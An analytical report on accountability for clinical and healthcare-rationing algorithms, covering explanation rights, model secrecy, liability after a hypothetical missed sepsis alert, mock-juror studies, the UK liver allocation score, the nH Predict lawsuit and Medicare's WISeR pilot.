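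The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had been used and how. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. A counterfactual explanation might be acceptable, telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The ruling therefore does not require a white box. A company could comply by giving a good explanation while keeping its model's weights secret, and publishing every weight would not guarantee compliance.

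The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. The company can't refuse merely by declaring its method secret, and a country can't have a law that always puts trade secrets first.

The case was about credit, but the same law applies to hospitals. If software automatically rejected a patient's application for a rehabilitation programme, the hospital might have to explain that the rejection depended mostly on the patient's age and two earlier missed appointments, and that the patient would have been accepted with only one missed appointment. If the software's seller objected, it would have to argue its case to the authority.

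The main limit is that the right certainly applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. If a doctor reads a risk score and then decides, the hospital can argue that a person made the decision. An earlier ruling of the same court, on the German credit agency SCHUFA in 2023, weakens that argument. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. This might cover a hospital where staff nearly always follow the score, but the court has not yet applied the reasoning to a doctor who uses clinical decision support.

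### The case for keeping models secret

The strongest commercial argument for secrecy is that a competitor could copy a published logistic regression in an afternoon, while the company that developed it may have spent years assembling and cleaning records from several health systems and testing the model. Patents give limited protection because US Supreme Court decisions in 2012 and 2014 made it hard to patent medical correlations and abstract calculations. If companies could not keep their formulas secret, some might not develop them.

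The risk of copying is a good argument against forcing companies to publish their weights, especially for white-box models, which are the easiest to copy. That risk may even encourage companies to prefer complicated models. Rudin similarly complained in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that companies can earn money from a black box as intellectual property, while a simple model would be hard to sell. But medical models can be funded without secrecy. Academic researchers developed CURB-65 and 2HELPS2B and published them in full. A company like Epic also sells the record system that runs the model, which a competitor would not get by copying the formula. The formula is worth even less if each hospital retrains the model on its own patients.

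The copying argument has little force against model cards, because a competitor can't rebuild a model from its intended use, the average age of its training patients and its sensitivity at a second hospital. Publishing a card can embarrass a company whose model has never had an outside test, but customers benefit from knowing this.

Developers have better grounds for complaining about the burden. They told ONC that it was costly, and of doubtful value, to support predictive tools that could use any item in a federal list of standard health data. ONC (2025) agreed that some items, such as the type of a patient's phone number, were unlikely to be useful to a model. But this complaint was about which data the software had to handle, so ONC could have fixed it without removing the model cards. ONC also argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower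 barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. That may be true, but more choice helps a hospital less if it can't compare the products. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the makers of record systems, welcomed several of the changes in HTI-5 without mentioning model cards.

The objection about uneven coverage was also fair. A company that sold a certified record system had to supply cards for its own tools, while a start-up selling a similar tool separately did not. California replied that the government should not lower its standards to those of the least regulated company. Extending the duty to every seller would also have removed the unfairness, but ONC's authority over certified record systems does not cover all of them.

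For most purposes, a hospital needs to know what a model predicts, which patients' data it was trained on and how it performed, and needs permission to test the model on its own patients and publish the result. It doesn't need the secret formula or code. A regulator investigating a suspected fault may need these, and the AI Act lets it read them in confidence. Full publication is most valuable for short formulas that many hospitals use, because outsiders can then question and correct them, as they did with the kidney equation.

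From 28 December, hospitals in the United States will have to negotiate for most of this. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements, to ask for them again with every update, and to monitor the tools themselves, since no federal certification rule will require the developer to do so. It also advises them to record how often staff override a tool, and points to Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, where such records showed how often human reviewers changed the result. A large university hospital can probably insist on these terms, but a rural hospital with one supplier and no data scientist may have to accept whatever the supplier will disclose.

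## Who answers when a patient is harmed

When a patient is harmed, accountability means that one party must explain its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which nobody has clearly assigned the responsibilities for a clinical AI system or made sure that people carry them out. Such a vacuum can exist even where laws apply, and each of the four main parties already answers to someone.

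| Party | Answers to | For what | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hospitals, regulators, courts | Design, testing, warnings and updates | Damages, recall, lost contracts |
| Hospital | Patients, regulators, courts | Choosing, installing and monitoring the software | Damages, orders to improve |
| Clinician | Employer, professional regulator, courts | The care of this patient | A finding of negligence, discipline, loss of licence |
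| Regulator | Government, parliament, sometimes courts | The products it allowed and its response to reports of faults | A public inquiry, new rules, rarely damages |

### One missed alert, two models

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery. At 9 pm a blood test finds a lactate of 4.4 mmol/litre, high enough to suggest sepsis. The hospital replaced its laboratory system a week ago, and since then lactate results have not reached the sepsis software. The software gives him a score of 4, below the 6 needed to trigger an alert. A junior doctor comes at 11 pm because the man is breathing fast, sees the low score and decides to look at him again in the morning. By 5 am the patient is in septic shock, and he dies two days later.

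In the first version of the case, the software is a published points score. The man gets two points for his breathing rate, one for his temperature and one for his pulse, for a total of 4. A lactate above 4 would add three more points, but the score treats a missing result as normal. In the second version, the software is a neural network that also gives him a score of 4.

| Question after the death | Readable score | Opaque network |
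|---|---|---|
| Did the software have the lactate result? | No, according to the log | No, according to the log |
| Would the result have set off the alert? | Yes, because 4 + 3 = 7 | Unknown until someone reruns the same version with the result added |
| How does the software treat missing results? | As normal, under a rule anyone can read | Unknown until someone tests it on many patients |
| Did the hospital test the software after changing laboratory systems? | The hospital's records should show this | The hospital's records should show this |
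| Could the doctor have noticed the gap? | Yes, by looking at the items | Only if the screen lists missing data |
| Would earlier treatment have saved him? | A question for medical experts | A question for medical experts |

The developer of the points score has to defend the decision to count a missing lactate as normal. Probably nobody decided how a missing result would affect the network's score. Investigators can still measure the effect by running the network on past patients with and without their lactate results, if the company has kept the version used that night and lets them run it. The company would then have to explain why it had not done this test itself.

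The hospital's failure is equally clear in both versions. It replaced its laboratory system without checking that results still reached the software.

The doctor is easier to blame for missing an error if the score is readable. The lactate result was in the patient's record, and a readable score would have included a line showing no lactate result, giving the doctor a reason to look for it. With the network, she saw only a 4. Readability gives clinicians a better chance of catching an error, but the apartment-price experiment suggests that people often miss errors in a formula they can see.

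A regulator would need to know whether other hospitals had the same failure, and it would learn this more from incident reports than from inspecting the model. Parliament could question a regulator that ignored such reports, but a patient would struggle to sue it, because it would be hard to establish that the regulator owed that patient a duty of care (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*).

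Fault is harder to establish with the network if the lactate result did arrive and the score was still 4. Anyone could see from a points score which signs had counted for too little, but the company can reply that its network detects 80% of sepsis cases and that this man was among the other 20%. One miss doesn't prove a defect in a product that everyone knew would miss some cases. His family would need evidence about many patients, for instance that the network misses sepsis twice as often after bowel surgery as in other patients.

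### The responsibility gap

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe two conditions that many philosophers set for moral responsibility. A person must have had control over the action, and must have understood the action and its likely consequences well enough. Someone who lacked that control or understanding is excused, unless recklessness or negligence was the reason.

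These conditions seem to excuse everyone when the network makes an unexplained miss. The doctor made the decision but could neither understand nor influence the score. The engineers built the network but did not choose its weights, could not have predicted this score and took no part in the man's care. Hospital managers were even less involved. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where people's work contributed to a death but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

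One reply is that the law can assign responsibility even if no one understands the network. It already makes employers pay for their employees' negligence, even when the employers did nothing wrong. A country could similarly make developers pay for certain kinds of missed alert. Lawton and colleagues cite a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for an insurance scheme in which clinicians and software companies would pool the risk.

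Such rules can compensate the family, but the hospital still doesn't learn how to prevent the next death. A company may also find it cheaper to keep paying for misses than to investigate them. The gap is narrower than claimed, because of the exception for negligence. A company that never tested its network on surgical patients can't use its ignorance as an excuse. The remaining misses, which careful testing would not have predicted, resemble a drug's rare side effects, for which a fund can compensate patients without blaming anyone.

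### The clinician as a liability sink

A rule can also place responsibility on the wrong person. Guidance from NHS England requires a health professional to take the final decision when AI gives advice, and warns that this person may be legally accountable for it. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part of a machine that absorbs unwanted heat. A "liability sink" absorbs the blame for a system that other people designed and chose. (Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.)

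In one example, software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and can only accept or overrule the recommendation. Doctors who reach a decision before seeing the recommendation face the same problem whenever the software disagrees. Automation bias makes it even harder to judge the advice independently.

Patients' lawyers have practical reasons to pursue the clinician, because a negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence than one against a software company, and the hospital, as employer, can afford to pay. But the hospital pays as employer only if the court finds the clinician at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that employers' cover therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a lawsuit can still harm the clinician professionally and personally, and developers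 have little incentive to improve their systems beyond what is profitable. It adds that professional regulation can remove poor clinical practice and that nothing comparable exists for software companies. That is a fair description of much of the decision support that escapes device review, but it is too strong for medical devices, which regulators can take off the market.

Many hospital staff think clinicians should be responsible, but not solely responsible. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 people at one NHS trust in the West Midlands, 28 of them clinicians and the rest AI developers and administrators. Of all 40 interviewees, 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it, so at least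 11 held both views. One doctor said "I'm the one signing the treatment orders" and asked how much developers would be blamed for wrong advice. Another expected that patients "might blame me, not the system" if AI wrongly recommended invasive tests. A third asked how to explain an alert to a patient without seeing the logic behind it.

An administrator in the study described logging every AI recommendation and whether staff followed it. These logs would help after a missed alert, but clinicians were concerned that they were not part of the process for investigating serious incidents. A developer wanted an agreed procedure for when the system gives a patient the wrong priority, because it was unclear whether the error was the user's or the algorithm's. The study covered one trust and included no patients, and 18 of the 58 people invited did not take part.

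Uncertainty about liability extends beyond Britain. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist expected to be liable for following AI advice that harmed a patient, but was unsure who would be responsible for the advice itself. In *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, 109 professionals at one Romanian centre averaged 11.6 out of 20 on an index of what they knew about liability for AI errors.

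### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The test for a breach is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done. In the sepsis case, the family's simplest argument is that the man was breathing fast after bowel surgery and the doctor did not look up a blood result in his record. That argument has little to do with AI. A claim against the network's developer would require access to the network and experts to test it. For either claim, the family would also need medical evidence that earlier treatment would probably have saved him.

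*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that existing case law allows courts to draw conclusions from gaps in the evidence caused by opacity, particularly against a party that failed to keep or disclose information it controlled. If the hospital had deleted its logs, or the company had not kept the old version of the network, a court could infer that the missing evidence would have helped the family, so the hospital and the company both have a reason to keep good records.

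Berz also argues that good average results don't by themselves oblige a doctor to rely on an AI system. The doctor would have that duty only if the hospital had validated the system and the doctor had enough information to judge whether it suits the patient. Berz requires more than London, who argued that proven accuracy was enough, but a hospital could probably provide much of the information the doctor needs about a black box.

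### Defective products and the new EU directive

Under product liability law, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. Lawton and colleagues explain why this has been of little use against software in England and Wales. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Courts also judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so later updates are irrelevant, and a producer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

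*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. Manufacturers are liable for defects caused by an update, or by the lack of a necessary safety update, while the software is under their control. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning and, if it is a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", whether it failed to do so. A sepsis alert seems to be such a product.

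If the network had received the lactate result and still missed the case, the family's claim might go like this:

1. The family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, such as the log and reports of similar misses.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can keep trade secrets confidential and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
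3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the family has shown that what it can't fully prove is likely.
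5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Complexity used to protect the company, but under the fourth step it can help the family. The family still has to show that a defect is likely, and one miss may not be enough. Results for many patients, broken down by type of surgery, would be much stronger evidence, and the family can now ask the court to order the company to disclose them. The law firm CMS notes that independent experts have usually explained such evidence, and expects that manufacturers will now have to help explain it to the person suing them.

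The directive should also make the clinician less of a liability sink. The company owes the family just as much even if the doctor was also at fault, and it can't exclude its liability to them by contract. A hospital could count as a manufacturer if it builds a model for its own use or substantially modifies one outside the seller's control. Retraining that the seller recommends, as Epic now does for its sepsis model, probably remains within the seller's control.

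The change will be gradual, because products already on the market stay under the old rules. Countries also have to pass their own laws to apply the directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The AI Act's rules on logging or instructions do not yet apply to medical devices, but once they do, a breach might lead a court to presume a defect.

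National law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants in such cases, then withdrew it. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over bringing the rules back.

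### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Most of the physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said they would completely disregard AI that disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. Experiments with mock jurors suggest this could be a mistake.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice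 Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants and two German groups. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US malpractice cases usually go before a lay jury.

| What the doctor did | US lay people, 2020 | US lay people, 2023 | German lay people | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
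| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Doctors who went against both the AI and usual practice had the lowest ratings in every group, though some of the differences were too small to be reliable. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose were not rated clearly higher than those who accepted it. Among US lay people, overruling standard advice lowered ratings by 1.9 points in 2020 and by 0.7 in 2023. The drop may reflect a change in attitudes or the different ways the two experiments recruited participants.

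Missed diagnoses are closer to the sepsis case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the version with a missed brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, nearly 75% when AI had found the bleed, and 50% when AI had missed it too. That last figure fell to a third when participants also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, an error rate that a hospital could supply for a black box too.

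The way a hospital organises the work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors in which AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that fear of being blamed for disagreeing with AI can lead to unnecessary follow-up tests.

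Jurors may also blame the software, which can't pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people to divide the fault in invented cases involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some to the AI system. After learning that the AI could not bear legal fault, participants often moved part of its share to the victim or the user. The cases did not involve clinical decision support, but in a hospital the user would usually be the clinician.

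All of these participants answered online, without hearing the arguments made in a full trial, and most real malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. None of the experiments compared a readable model with an opaque one, so they can't show whether jurors would judge a doctor more harshly if the doctor could have seen that the lactate was missing.

### Telling patients that AI was involved

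A hospital can tell a patient that a black-box AI shaped a diagnosis without explaining how it did so. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, proposes an "Algorithmic Disclosure Rule" that would require hospitals to acknowledge AI once it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, rather than serving as a background tool. The rule would not require a technical explanation, give patients a veto over AI or guarantee them an entirely human alternative.

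Rodriguez bases the proposal on the US case *Canterbury v. Spence*, under which doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important when deciding on care. Courts already treat it as relevant when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside doctor reads a scan. Rodriguez argues that an AI's judgement is relevant for the same reason, since patients have a right to know who or what exercised authority over their care.

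Deciding when AI becomes a "meaningful participant" is difficult. Machines have long interpreted heart tracings, and few patients would expect a notice about that. If every hospital letter includes a sentence about AI, patients may stop reading it. Patients also can't do much with the notice if they can't refuse the AI or learn how often it is wrong.

In *Who moved my scan?*, Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) go further than Rodriguez. They want hospitals to tell patients how a particular system trades accuracy against explainability, and possibly to let them choose. That might suit a decision about withdrawing treatment better than breast screening, and few hospitals are likely to run two models for the same task.

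A notice on admission would probably have changed nothing for the man with sepsis that night. His family needs the information more, because they can't ask for the software's log or bring a plausible claim against its developer if they don't know it was involved. Rodriguez's rule concerns consent to care, so hospitals would need a separate duty to tell families about the software after a death. Agyei's proposed framework for clinical AI includes communication with patients and ways to seek redress, but Agyei notes that the law does not yet impose every recommended duty.

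## Public scrutiny of algorithms that ration care

A failed sepsis alert harms the patient being monitored, but an algorithm that allocates donated organs or insurance money affects everyone who needs them, because a liver given to one patient can't go to another. Patients usually can't avoid such an algorithm by choosing a different hospital, and a faulty rule disadvantages the same groups every time. The public also donates the organs and provides much of the money. Whoever runs the algorithm therefore owes the public a justification, as well as the patients who lose out.

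Better predictions don't remove the need for those reasons. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that a liver scheme could have. It could treat the sickest people first (need), choose those likely to live longest after a transplant (utility), or choose those who would gain the most extra life from one (benefit). Take three invented patients:

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Gain |
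|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| B | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 16 | 14 |

Even if every figure is right, A ranks first by need, B by utility and C by benefit. Data cannot settle which of these goals to pursue, so someone has to choose.

### The public-reason argument

Jocelyn Maclure's argument about public reason applies most directly to decisions like these. Maclure argues that a decision affecting someone's vital interests is legitimate only if that person can find out and assess the reasons for it. People can't assess an algorithm's reasons if nobody can say how it reached its output. Maclure therefore wants the law to require organisations to be able to explain and justify the algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

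Maclure answers the familiar objection that doctors also can't fully explain their own judgements by arguing that people don't decide alone. Courts, appeal panels and administrative reviews make officials state their reasons and let others test them, which compensates for what any one person leaves unexplained. Maclure sees no equivalent for an opaque algorithm, because its engineers can't translate its code into a justification in ordinary language.

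The legal scholar Michael Da Silva draws the opposite conclusion from this point in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that if institutions can make up for the opacity of human judgement, they can do the same for software. A regulator can review trial results, and a publicly funded system can also require an assessment of a product's costs and benefits, neither of which depends on knowing how the product works.

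For rationing, Da Silva uses a widely accepted test by Norman Daniels and James Sabin called "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions:

1. The decisions are public.
2. They rest on reasons that are relevant to health care and that the people affected can be expected to accept.
3. People can ask for a review and appeal.
4. Regulation guarantees the first three conditions.

Da Silva argues that an unexplainable algorithm can meet all four. If a health system offers no appeals, it should create them, because banning black boxes would not fix that. Da Silva also thinks Maclure's argument faces a dilemma. Requiring knowledge of how the algorithm works would set a stricter standard than medicine has ever applied to drugs, but requiring only good reasons for using it would set a standard that defenders of black boxes already accept.

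This reply is convincing on whether to permit a tool, though Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) note in *Critical Engagement* that such arguments about legitimacy remain in dispute. The condition about appeals is harder to meet than Da Silva suggests. If a black box ranks a patient 40th for a liver, an appeal panel can check whether the hospital entered the right blood results, but the patient may believe that the ranking places everyone with the same disease too low. To judge that claim, the panel needs results for similar patients and a way to rerun the ranking with different data. Neither requires a readable model, but someone has to supply them.

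Four real systems differ in how far they met these conditions.

| System | What its owners published | Who could question it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US kidney allocation | Proposed formulas and their expected effects | Anyone, at meetings and in written comments | The planners dropped two proposals before launch |
| UK liver score | The method and regular outcome reports | Patient groups and doctors, but individual patients had no appeal | A correction for cancer in 2022, and a redesign after a review in 2025 |
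| nH Predict (private US insurer) | Very little | Patients who appealed or sued | A court ordered the insurer to disclose documents |
| WISeR (US Medicare) | The programme's rules, but little about its AI | Doctors and patients, and anyone who requested public records | The agency released records of its vendors' failures |

### The US kidney score

The network that allocates kidneys from deceased donors in the United States must invite public comment on changes to its rules. In the early 2000s it began to replace a system that relied heavily on waiting time. By 2007 its planners had a formula called "life years from transplant", which would have ranked patients largely by how much longer they would live with a new kidney than on dialysis. Critics objected that it would push older people down the list and that few patients could understand the formula.

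A simpler proposal in 2011 would have given priority for most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The planners dropped it because of concerns about age discrimination law.

The version that took effect in December 2014 estimates survival from the patient's age, time on dialysis, diabetes status and any earlier transplant. The 20% of patients with the best estimates get priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest. Older people are still at a disadvantage for those kidneys, but the rule explicitly limits that disadvantage to a fifth of the supply. The network also began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list later. This helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had referred them late.

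David Robinson tells this history in the book *Voices in the Code*. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues cite it in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* as evidence that public participation can reveal flaws the developers had not anticipated and can make the final system more legitimate. But they also note that the process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

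### The UK liver score

Britain introduced a national scheme for allocating donated livers in March 2018. It covers livers from donors who have died after a brain injury, about half of the total. For each liver, software uses 28 facts about the donor and the patients to predict how long every patient on the list would live with that liver and how long they would live without a transplant. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

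The predictions cover survival over only the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant would add 37 years to the younger patient's life and 11 to the older patient's. Within the five-year limit, the gains are 2 and 4 years, so the older patient gets the liver.

Real patients show the same pattern. Among people assessed at Scotland's liver transplant unit, the score gave these median predictions:

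| Age | Days of life without a transplant | Days of life with one | Transplant Benefit Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |
| 60 and over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |

The limit of five years, or 1,826 days, leaves almost no difference between the age groups after a transplant, so the ranking depends mostly on how soon people would die without one. Narayanan and colleagues observe that the scheme ended up measuring mainly need, although its stated goal was benefit. The developers had chosen five years because data on longer survival were not readily available.

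In 2015, a patient group warned through official channels that the limit would understate what younger people gain. The developers kept the limit in the 2018 launch version and in the 2022 revision.

The issue became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. She had learned of the score by accident, and her liver doctors knew little about it. No doctor could override the score, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She discovered the disadvantage to younger patients with a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built.

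NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, rejected the claim that nobody under 40 could get a liver through the score. It said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so in three years and another 285 had received livers by other routes. The score therefore doesn't exclude younger people completely, but these figures don't show whether it treats them fairly. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* repeats NHS figures reported by the BBC, in which younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

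The score's formulas are ordinary regressions, which a trained person can read, but another serious fault became clear only when researchers compared the formulas' predictions for the same patients. The developers had fitted separate formulas for patients with and without liver cancer, using different sets of records. Each formula could look reasonable by itself, yet changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, raised the predicted survival. For most of the first three years, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The 2022 revision corrected this.

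Some evidence also supports the scheme. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, with no loss of survival after transplants. The longer record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme began. Since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Averages like these can't show whether one age group is losing out to another.

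NHS Blood and Transplant also published technical documents, such as *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper on updating the score's estimates. Patients still found the score hard to follow. In *PSC Support's NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), charities asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for an explanation that patients and the public could understand. They also wanted the health service to reconsider how the score uses age.

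An official review largely agreed with them. Its draft recommended that a new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, and proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, welcomed the proposals in its September 2025 response, *NLOS*, but found it "deeply concerning" that the health service had not made some previously agreed changes in over five years. Ten years after the first warning, Manas (2025), the medical director for transplants, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that colleagues would now put it into practice.

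### nH Predict and a lawsuit

UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after they leave hospital. In November 2023 patients and bereaved families sued, alleging that the company had used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment. They also alleged that the company reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

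UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum calls the tool a guide to the help a patient may need and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. However, STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is right, staff had little room to disagree with the prediction, and nobody could have learned of the managers' instruction by reading the tool's code.

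The judge held that federal law blocked several of the claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends more on how people used nH Predict than on how it calculates.

That distinction shaped what UnitedHealth has to disclose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors. UnitedHealth must also name the people who developed the tool and produce its AI review board's records on it. It can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the court was not persuaded that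 they were relevant to the contract claims. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the tool's developer, naviHealth.

The litigation has been slow. UnitedHealth got its deadline for handing over the documents extended from 30 March to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence concerning the premiums members had paid, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Nearly three years after the lawsuit began, the central question of whether the tool had replaced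 doctors was still unresolved. The documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public sees only what enters the open court record.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance mainly for people over 65, has mostly paid for treatment without requiring approval in advance. The WISeR pilot changed this for selected procedures in six states in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that private companies use AI to review doctors' requests, and that a licensed clinician must approve every denial. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the companies can earn up to 20% of the money saved by refusing care. The EFF cites an estimate that the pilot could affect up to 6.4 million people.

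According to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026), the group requested records from Medicare's administrators on 29 January and then sued under the Freedom of Information Act. EFF released a second set of documents on 27 October, the same week the health department ended the federal model cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months the agency had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems that included late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a website for doctors that was not ready at launch. The agency had been checking its contractors but had not told the public what it found.

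In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%. It is unclear what the 62% measures, because PYMNTS, which had already published both numbers in July, described it as the approval rate "on first submission". Some of the later approvals may therefore reflect missing paperwork that doctors supplied rather than mistakes by the AI.

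On either reading, the pilot's first answer often changed, which is evidence that human review affected decisions. The figures don't show whether the clinicians were right, or how many patients waited in pain for the second answer. If the approval rate had stayed at 62%, an outsider would have needed a sample of cases to tell whether the AI was excellent or the clinicians were approving whatever it suggested.

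The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* reports that Congress's auditors at the GAO found the health department should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before starting it. Senate Democrats used that finding to challenge the pilot.

### What the public says it wants

Two citizens' juries in England weighed accuracy against explanation in AI systems in 2019, and Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published the results in 2021. Each jury had 18 members, who heard evidence and debated for five days. They compared three systems that ranged from accurate but unexplainable to less accurate but easy to explain. They then voted on which to use in four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants to interview and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme.

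The jurors favoured accuracy in the medical cases, but in the others they valued explanation at least as much. Jurors who wanted accuracy pointed to the effects of a wrong decision and to more efficient services. Those who wanted explanations thought they would help humans find and correct bias, and would show people how to improve their prospects. The second reason applies to a rejected job applicant but not to a patient who needs a kidney, because the patient can't become a better match.

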